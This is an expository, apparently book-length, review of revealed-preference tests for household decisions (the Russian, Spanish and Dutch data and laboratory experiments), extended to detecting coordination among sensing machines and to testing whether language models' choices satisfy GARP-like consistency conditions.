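Cherchye and colleagues applied the cooperative and non-cooperative revealed-preference tests to 148 Russian couples, with eight observations each. They treated rent, gas and wood fuel as shared, and used the purchases of single people to estimate how much of the other goods each partner consumed. About the same number of couples passed each test, and random choices failed the two tests about equally often. Some couples passed only the cooperative test, and others passed only the non-cooperative one.

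### Between cooperation and non-cooperation

People who live together usually care about each other, even if they don't coordinate everything they buy. Cherchye, Cosaert and colleagues (2017), in *Group consumption with caring individuals*, built a model in which each person still decides separately but also values the other's happiness. Its central quantity is a number θ between 0 and 1. For Ann, it measures how much she values an extra unit of money for Ben compared with one for herself. (The model assumes that she doesn't put relatively more weight on his happiness than he does.)

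When Ann buys heating, she now counts a fraction θ of what it is worth to Ben. If a unit costs 10, Ben would pay 4 for another unit and θ is 0.5, Ann stops buying when another unit is worth 8 to her, because 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10. She would stop at 10 if θ were 0, as in the non-cooperative model, and at 6 if θ were 1, as in the cooperative model. In general, if Ann would pay a for another unit of a shared good, Ben would pay b, and both have the same θ, the larger of a + θb and b + θa must equal the market price.

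For any fixed θ, a mixed-integer programme can test this condition together with GARP for each person. The economist can therefore try values from 0 to 1 in small steps and see which fit.

### Children choosing films and biscuits

One experiment involved 61 pairs of Belgian schoolchildren, from kindergarten to sixth grade. Each pair made nine choices between bundles of film time, mandarins and biscuits. They watched the film together, so it was a shared good, and they decided how to divide the food. Earlier, each child had made the same nine choices alone, with half the budget and film time at half the price. Those solo choices gave the researchers more information about each child's tastes.

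The measure of fit was the smallest total cut in the children's budgets that would remove every GARP violation. Out of a total of 432 per pair, the average cut was 5.9 for the cooperative model, 6.0 for the non-cooperative model and 5.5 for the caring model. For random choices, the average was around 26 for all three models.

Cherchye and colleagues report that the caring model fits significantly better than the cooperative and non-cooperative models, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The caring model includes both as special cases, so it can never fit worse, and the difference will be statistically significant if enough pairs fit even slightly better. Its improvement over the cooperative model is less than 0.1% of the budget.

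For 14 pairs, the choices determined θ almost exactly. For 26 pairs, every value from 0 to 1 fitted equally well, so their choices gave no information about how far they cooperated. On average, the lowest value that fitted was 0.21 and the highest was 0.82.

The upper limit on θ tended to be higher for pairs who spent a lot of time together at school and for pairs whom teachers rated as more assertive. Both results are tentative because the comparison included only 58 pairs, and the assertiveness result depended on the statistical method.

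### Which data can separate the models

Even perfect data on purchases can't show that θ measures affection. Cherchye and colleagues prove that a couple with no feelings for each other would make the same purchases if, for each unit of a shared good Ann bought, Ben paid her a fraction θ of what it was worth to him, and she did the same for him. If the couple cooperates fully, caring about each other's happiness has no testable consequences.

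For the other comparisons, the answer depends on the data:

| Models compared | Data that can separate them | Data that can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All goods shared, or any efficient household | Three purchases of three goods | Demand near one set of prices |
| All goods private, or any efficient household | Four purchases of three goods | Any three purchases; demand near one set of prices |
| Nash bargaining, or any efficient division of private goods | Each person's consumption, plus information on their disagreement points | Each person's consumption alone |
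| Cooperation or non-cooperation | Purchases that include shared goods | Purchases of private goods only |

The middle column lists the kinds of data in which some choices fit one model but not the other. Even with such data, a particular couple's choices may fit both.

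## What household data show and how often the tests can fail

Before 2009, economists had run revealed-preference tests on real couples only for Chiappori's model of working hours. Cherchye and colleagues were the first to test the general collective model on household data.

The data come from the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey, which returns to the same homes year after year. The sample covers eight rounds between 1994 and 2003 and consists of 108 people living alone and 148 couples with no children or relatives at home. All of them had jobs, which reduces the risk that a change in free time altered what they bought. The purchases fall into 21 categories, from potatoes, eggs and tobacco to clothing, car fuel and rent. Food made up 40 percent of the average budget. Each round covers one week's spending, and prices are averages of what households in the same region reported.

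Each household was tested separately, so the tests did not assume that different households had the same tastes. All 108 single people satisfied GARP, but 31 of the 148 couples (21 percent) violated it. No couple broke the six rules. All the couples also passed the test for situation-dependent dictatorship, so every couple's purchases are consistent with efficient decisions.

Most of these couples could not have failed the collective test. The 117 couples that satisfied GARP passed it automatically. For 21 of the other 31, the violation involved only two of the eight purchases, and two purchases can never contradict the collective model. For eight of the remaining ten, only three purchases were relevant to the test.

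### What random spending would show

Passing a test is little evidence for a model if almost any behaviour would pass. Economists therefore measure a test's power, which is the probability that it rejects behaviour that does not follow the model. The usual example of such behaviour, which Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987, is a household spending its whole budget at random.

Cherchye and colleagues adapted this idea to data in which many households never buy certain goods, such as tobacco, or buy them only occasionally, such as clothes. If a couple bought clothing in six of its eight rounds, the simulated couple buys clothing in each round with probability 6/8. Each good it buys gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the simulation divides the couple's actual budget in proportion to these numbers. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each couple.

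On average, only 12.6 percent of the simulated couples violated GARP. About seven in eight therefore appeared to maximise a single utility function, even though their simulated choices did not come from maximising utility. Eight observations provide few opportunities for a contradiction. If a couple could afford more of everything in one round than in another, its purchases in those two rounds cannot contradict each other directly.

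The real couples violated GARP more often than the simulated ones. Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2012), in *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights*, use a score that Beatty and Crawford proposed. The score is the percentage of random choices that fail a test minus the percentage of real choices that fail it. A score of 100 means that all real choices pass and all random ones fail, and a score of 0 means that both fail equally often. For the Russian couples, the unitary model scores 12.6 − 20.9 = −8.3.

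The collective model's score can't be much above 0 on these data. Any purchases that break the six rules also fail the test for situation-dependent dictatorship, and only 0.05 percent of simulated couples failed that test. The general test therefore rejects at most about one in 2,000 couples who spend at random. If all 148 couples had spent at random, most likely none would have failed.

### Limits on each partner's share

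Since almost any choices pass the general model's test, Cherchye and colleagues looked for stricter versions that the couples would still pass. They required each partner to receive at least a set share of the budget in every round. With a minimum of 40 percent, the test gives Ann either 40 or 60 percent of everything the couple bought in a given round, and gives Ben the rest. The computer then checks whether any of the 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of shares over the eight rounds lets both of them satisfy GARP.

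With a minimum share of 50 percent, the shares can't vary and the test is the same as GARP for the whole household. A minimum of 0 gives situation-dependent dictatorship.

| Minimum share | Real couples that failed (of 148) | Simulated couples that failed, on average | Chance that at least one of 148 simulated couples failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 31 | 12.63% | 100% |
| 49.5% | 19 | 11.74% | 100% |
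| 49% | 16 | 10.17% | 100% |
| 47% | 5 | 5.89% | 100% |
| 45% | 1 | 4.05% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.15% | 96.3% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.77% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.32% | 38.3% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.05% | 7.5% |

As the minimum falls from 50 to 40 percent, the number of couples that fail drops from 31 to 0, but power drops too, from 12.6 to 2.2 percent. A minimum of 45 percent has the best score in the table, 3.4.

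A pass at 40 percent means that a couple's purchases can be explained with each partner always getting at least 40 percent, but the couple may have shared the money less evenly. In one of the examples with bread and coffee, the household spent 18 of its 20 on Ann on day 1 and 18 of its 20 on Ben on day 2. Each day's bundle would have cost 19 at the other day's prices, so the household violated GARP. It still passes this test with a minimum of 48 percent. If Ann gets 48 percent of the day-1 bundle and 52 percent of the day-2 bundle, she has 9.60 to spend on day 1. Her part of the day-2 bundle would have cost 0.52 × 19 = 9.88 that day, more than she had, so her choices don't conflict. The same calculation works for Ben with the days swapped.

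In general, if the violation involves only two purchases, the couple passes with a minimum share a whenever each bundle, at the other day's prices, would have cost more than a/(1 − a) of what the couple spent that day. This threshold is 82 percent for a minimum share of 45 percent and 98 percent for a minimum share of 49.5 percent. The table therefore mostly shows how small the violations were.

### One couple or the whole sample

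The last column of the table looks much more favourable to the tests than the third. The difference comes from the number of couples. If each of 148 couples has a 2.15 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 0.0215)¹⁴⁸ ≈ 0.96.

Cherchye and colleagues put more weight on this sample-level figure. They accept a model only if every household passes, so they want to know how often a whole sample of households spending at random would pass. They agree that household-level power matters more for recovering a couple's preferences or predicting what the couple will buy. They say household-level power is low because they have only eight observations per household, let each household have its own tastes, and know almost nothing about who consumed what.

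This defence applies to the hypothesis that all 148 couples spend at random, which few people would believe. If ten couples spent at random and the rest passed, at least one of the ten would fail the test with a 40 percent minimum only about 20 percent of the time. For situation-dependent dictatorship, the chance of at least one failure is only 7.5 percent even if all 148 couples spend at random.

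The researchers also ran a more powerful version of the test, in which a couple's shares can change only when its purchases violate GARP. All the couples still pass with a minimum of 0, one fails at 20 percent, three at 30 percent and nine at 40 percent. Household-level power is above 10 percent at every minimum. However, the researchers took the dates of the permitted changes from the same purchases they were testing. For the 117 couples with no violation, the shares can never change, so the test is the same as GARP, which those couples had already passed. If simulated spending for these couples fails GARP at the average rate, they account for about 10.0 percentage points of the 10.4 percent power at a minimum of 0.

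### Did bargaining power shift?

Seven of the 31 couples that violated GARP satisfy it when the first two rounds and the last six are tested separately. Cherchye and colleagues suggest that the balance of power in these couples shifted once, between the second and third rounds, and they interpret the other violations similarly. They argue that because the single people all passed, individual tastes probably stayed the same over the period, so something else must have changed for the couples.

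None of the 108 singles failed, while 31 of the 148 couples did. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the singles may have faced an easier test. Cherchye and colleagues report power only for the couples. If 12.6 percent of random spending by singles would have failed, as with the couples, the chance of all 108 passing would be less than one in a million, and the singles' results would be highly informative. If only 1 percent would have failed, 108 random spenders would all pass about a third of the time, and the results would provide little evidence about whether anyone's tastes were stable.

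Measurement error could also explain the failures. Twelve of the 31 couples pass once the shares can vary between 49.5 and 50.5 percent. For a violation between two purchases, this means the couple would have saved less than 2 percent of its budget on either day by buying the other day's bundle. A regional average price can easily differ from what a couple paid by more than that. But the singles' prices had the same flaw and no single failed, so price errors would have to matter more for couples than for singles.

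Cherchye and colleagues infer shifts in power from the violations alone, so independent evidence of those shifts would help. The violations would be much easier to attribute to bargaining if they tended to come just after one partner lost a job or got a large raise.

### Allowing for errors in the data

Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, developed a test that allows for people misreporting what they bought. It checks whether some set of true purchases could fit the model for every household and differ from the reported ones only by errors that cancel out on average. For survey data, they require errors in total spending to average zero across households in each period. People can still understate spending on one kind of good if they overstate spending on another.

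For each household, the computer draws many sets of errors that would make the purchases fit the model. It then gives some draws more weight than others to bring the average error as close to zero as possible. If the average stays further from zero than chance would explain, the test rejects the model.

They applied this to a Spanish survey from 1985 to 1997, with 185 single people and 2,004 couples who each reported their spending on 17 kinds of goods in four consecutive quarters. The model they tested is stricter than GARP. It also assumes that a household plans its spending over time, values each later quarter at a fixed fraction of the one before, and can save and borrow. An exact test, with no allowance for error, rejected this model for 84.3 percent of singles and 89.8 percent of couples. In simulations where every household followed the model but the data contained errors, the exact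 test still rejected it for 79.4 percent of households. Errors in the data could therefore explain most of the rejections in Spain.

The new test, which allows for measurement error, did not reject the model for singles (p = 0.17) but firmly rejected it for couples. Aguiar and Kashaev did not reject a collective version of the model for couples, though they checked only some of the conditions it implies. These results look similar to the Russian ones, but here measurement error can't be the whole explanation.

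The test statistic was 71.0 for couples and 6.5 for singles, and the model is rejected if the statistic exceeds about 9.5. But there were eleven times as many couples as singles, and for a given departure from the model, the statistic grows roughly in proportion to the number of households. If the singles departed from the model as much as the couples did, their statistic would probably be about 7 to 10. So 6.5 is only weak evidence that the model fits singles better than couples.

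The result also depends on which errors the test allows. Aguiar and Kashaev assumed that errors in total spending average zero. They had no records to check the Spanish answers against, so they relied on Danish and Swedish comparisons, in which the survey averages for total spending were about right. When they instead required the errors in each quantity to average zero, they strongly rejected the model.

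Aguiar and Kashaev's second application uses a laboratory experiment in which 154 people, each deciding alone, made 50 choices each by picking a point on a graph of their budget. Only 13 percent satisfied GARP exactly. Aguiar and Kashaev could not reject utility maximisation when they assumed that subjects misread the prices but were right on average. They did reject it when they assumed that the only errors were in picking the intended point. GARP violations are common with 50 choices per person, so a violation is not evidence of a second decision maker.

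### Couples with children

*Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (Gauthier, 2024) used the same method to test a collective model of parents. In the model, each parent cares about their own leisure and spending, what the household shares, and the children's welfare. The children's welfare is not observed directly, but the model assumes that it depends on the time each parent spends with the children and the money the parents spend on them.

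The data cover 132 Dutch couples with children, each observed three times between 2008 and 2017. They include each parent's working hours, childcare hours and private spending. Gauthier allowed for errors in childcare hours and in spending on children, as long as they average zero across households.

The data did not reject the model. Gauthier also estimated how much the children's welfare rises when both parents' time and spending on the children rise by the same percentage. Earlier studies usually assumed that welfare rises by that percentage too. Gauthier's 95 percent confidence set implies that a 10 percent increase in all three inputs raises welfare by only about 2.6 to 3.9 percent.

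Besides revealed preference, this estimate relies on the assumption that time and money combine according to a Cobb-Douglas function. Gauthier also proves that GARP provides no information about these returns unless one limits how much the value that parents place on their children's welfare can vary. Gauthier acknowledges that the sample is small for a method that is reliable only in large samples, and with three observations per couple, the test probably has little power.

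### Are single people a fair comparison?

The argument from the Russian data uses people living alone to learn about people in couples. It is less convincing if the two groups have different tastes to begin with, and Hubner found some evidence that they do.

Hubner's test uses three purchases of three goods. It classifies single people by whether they could have afforded each of the other two bundles at each purchase. These six yes-or-no answers give 2⁶ = 64 possible types. For couples, the test also records whether they could have afforded both of the other bundles together at each purchase, which adds three answers and gives 512 types. The types of one couple, one single man and one single woman can be combined in about 2.1 million ways. Only 2,996 of these combinations allow the partners in an efficient couple to have the same preferences as the two single people. If singles and couples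 have the same mix of preferences, some mixture of these 2,996 combinations must reproduce the share of each type in the data.

The evidence against this is strong in the Dutch data, which cover 605 couples and 463 singles and give a p-value of 0.000. It is weaker elsewhere. Hubner ran the test on ten sets of three years from later rounds of the Russian survey, using purchases of dairy, bread and meat, and only two of the ten p-values are below 0.05. Four of the ten Spanish p-values are below 0.05, but each of those tests had at most 15 single people. Results are also more mixed for goods that couples partly share, such as housing and energy.

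Hubner's result makes the singles less useful as a guide to how stable couples' tastes are. It doesn't show that the Russian couples' tastes changed, because two people can have different tastes that both stay constant. The result also casts doubt on studies that use single people's purchases to estimate what each partner in a couple consumes, including the comparison of cooperative and non-cooperative couples in Russia.

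In Hubner's counts from the Dutch data, 83 of the 463 singles (18 percent) violated GARP with only three purchases each, while just 7 of the 605 couples broke the six rules. The couples took a far easier test, so these figures don't show that couples are more rational than single people.

### The same people, alone and in pairs

A laboratory experiment can avoid most of these difficulties. Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock recruited 102 students, each of whom came with a friend or romantic partner. Each student made nine choices alone and nine with their partner, and half of the pairs made the joint choices first. Each time they had €10 to spend on red wine, orange juice and M&Ms, whose prices varied between 1 and 9 cents a unit. For the joint choices, the pairs also stated what percentage of each good each student would get. Every pair later received one of the bundles they had chosen together.

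The tests had much more power with these choices than with the Russian data. The budget stayed fixed while prices varied greatly, so participants had many chances to contradict their earlier choices. When the researchers simulated random behaviour by drawing from other participants' choices at the same prices, 82 percent of the simulated individuals violated GARP.

The table shows the percentage of real choices that passed each test and, in brackets, the percentage of random choices that failed. The last two columns allow for small mistakes, much as a CCEI cut-off of 0.975 would.

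| Test | No mistakes | Small mistakes | Score with small mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals: one utility function | 92% (82%) | 99% (66%) | 65 |
| Pairs: one utility function | 90% (82%) | 98% (63%) | 61 |
| Pairs: efficient, constant Pareto weight | 63% (97%) | 92% (93%) | 85 |
| Pairs: efficient, weight within 10% of a constant | 65% (97%) | 96% (92%) | 88 |
| Pairs: efficient, any weights | 84% (91%) | 98% (85%) | 83 |

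The pairs behaved like a single consumer almost as often as the individuals did, so deciding together did not in itself produce GARP violations. The bargaining explanation for the Russian couples could still hold, because the students made all their choices in one session, when their bargaining power was unlikely to change, whereas the Russian couples' purchases spanned nine years.

With no mistakes allowed, fewer pairs of students passed the efficiency test than the test for a single utility function, even when the pairs' weights could vary freely. The efficiency test was harder to pass here because the researchers knew what each student would get. This extra information gave it much more power than the test on the pair's total purchases, which also explains why efficiency gets the higher scores once the test allows small mistakes.

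Some of the pairs that failed may still have chosen efficiently. The test assumes convex preferences, and when the researchers dropped that assumption, they could no longer reject efficiency for the pairs. The test also assumes that neither member of a pair cares what the other consumes. Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the willingness-to-pay for others’ consumption*, relaxed this assumption in a study of joint decisions by children and found that altruism varied from pair to pair.

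Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock conclude that a model in which bargaining power varies a little describes the students best. With small mistakes allowed, a constant bargaining weight fits 47 of the 51 pairs and a weight that stays within 10 percent of a constant fits 49, so the case for letting the weight vary depends on two pairs.

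## Detecting coordination among machines whose separate actions are observed

The students' joint choices were informative because the researchers knew what each student would get. Similarly, engineers who study groups of machines can often measure what each machine does. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, ask whether an outside observer can use these measurements to detect coordination. ("Inverse RL", or inverse reinforcement learning, means estimating a system's objective from its behaviour.) They define coordination as Pareto efficiency and adapt the household test to check for it.

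### From purchases to signals

The work began with radars. Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022), in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, considered several radars that track one moving object. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, spells out the analogy with a household. In round t, a vector pₜ describes how erratically the object moves in each direction, and radar i responds with a vector xₜⁱ, which describes how precisely it measures each direction. Precision takes power, and the radars have a limited amount between them. With M radars, the limit is

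pₜ·(xₜ¹ + … + xₜᴹ) ≤ 1.

So pₜ corresponds to prices, and each radar's response to its consumption. Setting the budget to 1 is only a choice of units.

Multi-objective optimisation finds an efficient choice given several known objectives. In inverse multi-objective optimisation, the analyst observes the choices and tests whether any set of objectives, one per machine, would make all of them efficient. Such a set always exists for a single round, so the analyst needs several rounds with different prices.

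The 2025 paper reverses the roles. One radar tracks several drones, its signal sets the prices, and the drones' manoeuvres are the responses. The shared budget is a limit on how precisely the radar can track the group. Snow and Krishnamurthy derive this budget by arguing that the radar's precision rises with the size of the manoeuvres, which they model as random disturbances to each drone's path. But in the standard tracking filter they use, larger disturbances make a target harder to follow. Drones that have to stay hidden would then face a lower limit on their manoeuvres, whereas a budget sets an upper limit, so the analogy would fail. This problem doesn't arise when the budget is a power limit shared by several sensors. Snow and Krishnamurthy also suggest applying the test to base stations that share radio spectrum and to generators that supply one grid.

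### The inequalities

According to the paper's main theorem, the data are consistent with coordination exactly when there are numbers uₜⁱ and λₜⁱ > 0, for each machine and round, such that for every machine i and every pair of rounds s and t,

uₛⁱ − uₜⁱ ≤ λₜⁱ pₜ·(xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ).

These are Afriat's inequalities, written once for each machine. A linear programme is enough to test them because the analyst sees what each machine did. Economists had to use an integer programme for households because they didn't know how the purchases were split among the members. Three machines observed for ten rounds give 60 unknowns and 270 inequalities, which a computer can check almost instantly.

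If the numbers exist, Afriat's construction turns them into a utility function for each machine. The analyst can use these functions to predict how the group would respond to new prices. Each set of Pareto weights gives one prediction, and trying all the weights gives every efficient response. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest estimating the weights, and inferring which machine has priority, by comparing the predictions with what the group then does. As with a household, a machine's share of the budget is easier to interpret than its weight, and here the analyst can observe it directly.

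A designer can also build a machine to resist this kind of analysis. Krishnamurthy describes a method in which a single machine alters its responses slightly, so that its true utility function only barely satisfies Afriat's inequalities. The machine gives up some performance to make its objective harder to identify.

### Distance from efficiency

If no such numbers exist, one can ask how far the data are from passing. Snow and Krishnamurthy use the smallest r for which

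uₛⁱ − uₜⁱ ≤ λₜⁱ (pₜ·(xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ) + r)

has a solution for all machines and rounds. This ignores any comparison in which the alternative would have saved less than r. In the first violation with bread and coffee, the household could have saved 10 of its 20 on day 1 and 4 on day 2. Any r above 4 removes the violation, so the distance is 4, or 0.2 once the budget is scaled to 1. That is 1 minus the CCEI of 0.8. The two measures can differ for a machine whose spending varies between rounds, because r is a fixed amount and the CCEI works with a fraction of each round's spending.

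### Allowing for noise

Real measurements contain errors, and even small ones can make a coordinating group fail the test. *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) introduced a detector that allows for such errors, and the 2025 paper applies it to machines in general.

Suppose the analyst measures xₜⁱ + eₜⁱ, where eₜⁱ is random noise with a known distribution. Let r* be the distance from efficiency in the noisy data, and let N be the largest value of pₜ·(eₜⁱ − eₛⁱ) over all machines and pairs of rounds. If the true responses satisfy the inequalities, the noise can make any one of them fail by at most N. Adding N to the right-hand side makes them all hold, so r* can't be larger than N.

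The analyst can't observe N but can simulate it. The detector works as follows:

1. Draw random noise many times and calculate N each time.
2. Calculate r* from the measured responses.
3. Find the share of the simulated values of N that exceed r*.
4. Reject coordination if this share is at or below a chosen threshold γ.

For a coordinating group, r* can fall in the top 5 percent of the distribution of N only if the actual N does too, which happens 5 percent of the time. With γ = 0.05, the probability of wrongly rejecting coordination is therefore at most 5 percent, apart from simulation error.

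A "false alarm" here means deciding that a coordinating group is not coordinating. Someone looking for hidden coordination may worry more about the opposite mistake, seeing coordination where there is none, and the theorem does not bound the rate of that mistake. The paper calls the detector optimal because replacing r* with any value between r* and N can only raise the false-alarm rate. This is a weak form of optimality, since a detector that always reported coordination would never give a false alarm.

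### The simulations

Snow and Krishnamurthy simulated three machines over ten rounds. Each response had two components, and prices were drawn at random between 0.1 and 1.1. The coordinating machines maximised the equally weighted sum of three utility functions: x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂ and √x₁ × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the components of a machine's own response. For comparison, they also drew each component of each response at random between 0 and 1. They simulated N 500 times for each test and ran 300 simulations in all.

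For the coordinating machines, the share in step 3 was 1 at every noise level Snow and Krishnamurthy tried. For the random responses, it rose as the noise increased, so the two cases became harder to tell apart. They suggest setting γ close to 1 when noise is low, because this catches more random responses without rejecting the coordinating machines. But at γ = 0.99 the theorem guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 99 percent, so the evidence for a low rate would come only from the simulations.

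The random responses are also an easy comparison because they ignore the shared budget. At the average price of 0.6, each machine's response costs 0.6, so the three together cost 1.8 on average, when the limit is 1. When noise is low, an analyst could often spot this by adding up the costs.

The coordinating machines also violate the theorem's assumption of concave utility functions, since two of the three functions are not concave. Doubling a machine's budget quadruples the best value of x₁x₂ it can reach and nearly triples that of √x₁ × x₂. The highest total therefore comes from giving the whole budget to one machine. At the prices in the simulation, that machine would be the second in about 98 percent of rounds and never the third. Yet the paper reports recovering the shape of all three utility functions, which would be impossible if the third machine never received anything. The software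 may have stopped at a local optimum.

Another set of five-round simulations tested how well the reconstructed utility functions predict efficient responses, comparing the ordinary reconstruction with a "distributionally robust" one. The robust method considers every noise distribution within a set distance of the observed data and chooses the numbers u and λ that minimize the worst-case expected violation. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024) had already tried this with different utility functions in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*. The 2025 results cover four noise levels.

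| | Average error | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, ordinary | 0.063 | 0.901 |
| 2024, robust | 0.069 | 0.462 |
| 2025, ordinary | 5.96–6.03 | 6.45–6.53 |
| 2025, robust | 5.10–5.17 | 5.72–5.77 |

The robust method nearly halved the worst-case error in 2024 but reduced it by only 10 to 12 percent in 2025. The 2025 errors hardly change as the variance of the noise rises from 0.5 to 3. Even the lowest level of noise may have obscured the data. If three machines share a budget of 1 equally, each component of a response is typically around 0.3, while the standard deviation of the noise is at least 0.7.

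### When the analyst sees only totals

Sometimes an observer can measure a group's combined output but attribute only part of it to particular machines. Krishnamurthy treats this as the household problem with assignable quantities, where the output attributed to each machine in a round sets a minimum for that machine. The analyst must then search for a suitable split of the total with the mixed-integer programme that Cherchye and colleagues developed for private goods.

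If the analyst observes only the machines' totals, the test loses most of its power, as well as the speed of the linear programme. Three machines can't fail it unless their responses have at least four components and the analyst observes at least four rounds. Responses in the 2025 simulations had two components, so even the random responses would have passed.

### Independent machines also pass

When the analyst sees every response, no inequality connects one machine to another, because each machine's numbers appear only in its own inequalities. By Afriat's theorem, the group therefore passes the test exactly when each machine satisfies GARP on its own. Krishnamurthy includes this condition in his version of the theorem.

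Suppose three sensors have never exchanged a signal. Each maximises its own fixed utility function within its own power limit, which a lottery resets every round. All three satisfy GARP, so they pass the test for coordination. The noise-tolerant detector also classifies them as coordinating at least 95 percent of the time when γ is 0.05, because its guarantee applies to any machines whose true responses satisfy the inequalities. Snow and Krishnamurthy nevertheless say that an analyst can use the detector to determine "whether their responses could be explained by independent, uncoordinated policies". Testing that claim requires a comparison with independent maximisers rather than random responses, and independent maximisers would have scored as well as the coordinating machines.

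The test is mathematically correct here, since the sensors' choices are efficient, just as Ann and Ben's were when each spent their own share. The problem is using efficiency as the definition of coordination. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, a tutorial on the method, point out that each machine's utility depends only on its own action and that the shared limit links the machines. But the inequalities hold however the machines came to divide that limit.

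Another test in Krishnamurthy's monograph makes the same point. It asks whether the data could come from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. It covers concave potential games, where one concave function captures every player's incentive to change their action. The data pass if there are numbers vₜ and λₜⁱ > 0 such that, for every pair of rounds,

vₛ − vₜ ≤ the sum, over all machines i, of λₜⁱ pₜ·(xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ).

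Adding up the coordination inequalities for all the machines gives the condition in the test for players who each pursue their own interest, with vₜ equal to the sum of the uₜⁱ. Any group that passes the coordination test therefore also passes this one.

Machines that work closely together can still fail the test. Suppose two sensors share two tasks, and both get a payoff equal to the total effort on whichever task receives less. Prices are (1, 2) in round 1 and (2, 1) in round 2, and their combined budget is 6 in each round. They do best by putting a total of 2 units into each task. If the first sensor always takes the more expensive task, its responses are (0, 2) and then (2, 0). Each response costs 4 at the prices in its own round, when the other would have cost 2, so the sensor violates GARP. The test rejects coordination even though no affordable plan would improve the payoff. Allowing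 each machine's utility to depend on what the others do would correct this, but it would bring back the unknown personalised prices and make the test easier to pass.

*Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) has the same issue. It considers a designer, such as a spectrum regulator, who adjusts the rules of a game until the players' choices maximise the sum of their utilities. The designer sees only the choices, and measures progress by a "Pareto gap" similar to r. Each player has a separate constraint in this model, and the paper proves that the gap can be zero exactly when each player's choices satisfy a version of GARP on their own. Suppose two firms transmit at full power on the same channels and drown out each other's signals. Both might gain from using less power. But if each firm divides its power between channels consistently,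 the gap is zero, because utility functions that ignore the interference fit the data. A gap of zero therefore doesn't show that the firms' choices maximise the sum of their actual utilities.

An analyst who knows the shared limit has some evidence that the inequalities leave out. If each machine's spending varies widely from round to round but the total always equals the limit, something is probably linking the machines.

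### Fixed weights or changing weights

Another problem with the theorem in the 2025 paper is that it treats the inequalities as equivalent to the group maximising a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in every round. Maximising with fixed weights is a stronger condition than satisfying the inequalities.

In an efficient couple, Ben's Pareto weight equals the ratio of Ann's λ to his. Likewise, if μⁱ is machine i's weight, μⁱλₜⁱ must be the same for every active machine in round t. If the weights are fixed, the ratio of any two machines' λs must stay constant across rounds. The published inequalities leave every λₜⁱ free, so the weights can change from round to round.

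Ann and Ben are a counterexample. When Ann had 18 of the 20 on day 1 and Ben had 18 on day 2, each of them satisfied GARP, so the published inequalities have a solution. But no fixed weights can explain their choices, because fixed weights would have made the household behave like a single consumer, and the household's total purchases violated GARP.

The 2024 paper and the tutorial also state the theorem with fixed weights. The tutorial cites Cherchye and colleagues for the proof, but their household model lets the weights change. Krishnamurthy indexes the weights by round, which is correct for a shared budget. The 2026 paper avoids the problem because each player has a separate constraint, so no common budget links the λs.

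The fixed-weight version is easy to repair. Rescaling each machine's utility function makes all the weights equal, and the machines must then share a single λₜ in each round:

uₛⁱ − uₜⁱ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ).

This is still a linear programme, but with 40 unknowns instead of 60 for three machines and ten rounds. Adding the inequalities over all machines gives Afriat's inequalities for the group's total response, so the total must satisfy GARP too.

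The repaired test can catch some independent machines whose separate limits fluctuate, but Ann and Ben would still pass if they were two machines that never communicated and each had a limit of 10 every day.

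## Whether language models choose as if they had one utility function

An analyst usually sees only a language model's overall choices, not what each part of the model contributed to them, so the natural first test is the one for a single decision maker. If the choices violate GARP, one possible explanation is that the model has several components whose influence shifts from one choice to the next.

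In a test Andrews describes, the tester would give the model a role and a budget and ask it to divide the money among several goods. After many rounds with different prices and incomes, the tester would compute the CCEI. A developer could also train the model to reduce 1 − CCEI, which would make its choices more consistent, though a model that satisfies GARP may still have goals nobody wants. Neither the test nor the training requires people to judge which answers are right, and a computer can generate far more budgets than a human volunteer would tolerate.

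Andrews reports no new results, and the existing studies use such different tasks that their scores don't fit on one scale.

### Portfolio choices in a single token

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several smaller models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Most prompts offered two investment portfolios, A and B, and stated the expected return and standard deviation of each. The model had to answer with one token (a word or part of a word), so it couldn't reason in writing first.

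They did not test GARP or compute a CCEI. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six related conditions:

| Condition | What a perfect score means | Range across the twelve models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 |
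| Transitivity | If it favours a over b and b over c, it favours a over c | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio doesn't change the odds between the first two | 0.122–0.920 |

Transitivity comes closest to GARP, since both rule out cycles. Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95, while choosing at random would score about 0.5.

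The low scores come from how the prompt presents the options. When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o put almost all its probability on one label. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 for independence corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds between two portfolios when a worse one is added to the list. Buchanan and Foster consider the preference for a label harmless, because it affects choices only when the portfolios are identical or nearly so. They removed it from the transitivity scores by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging. A user sees only one order, so the model's answers may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

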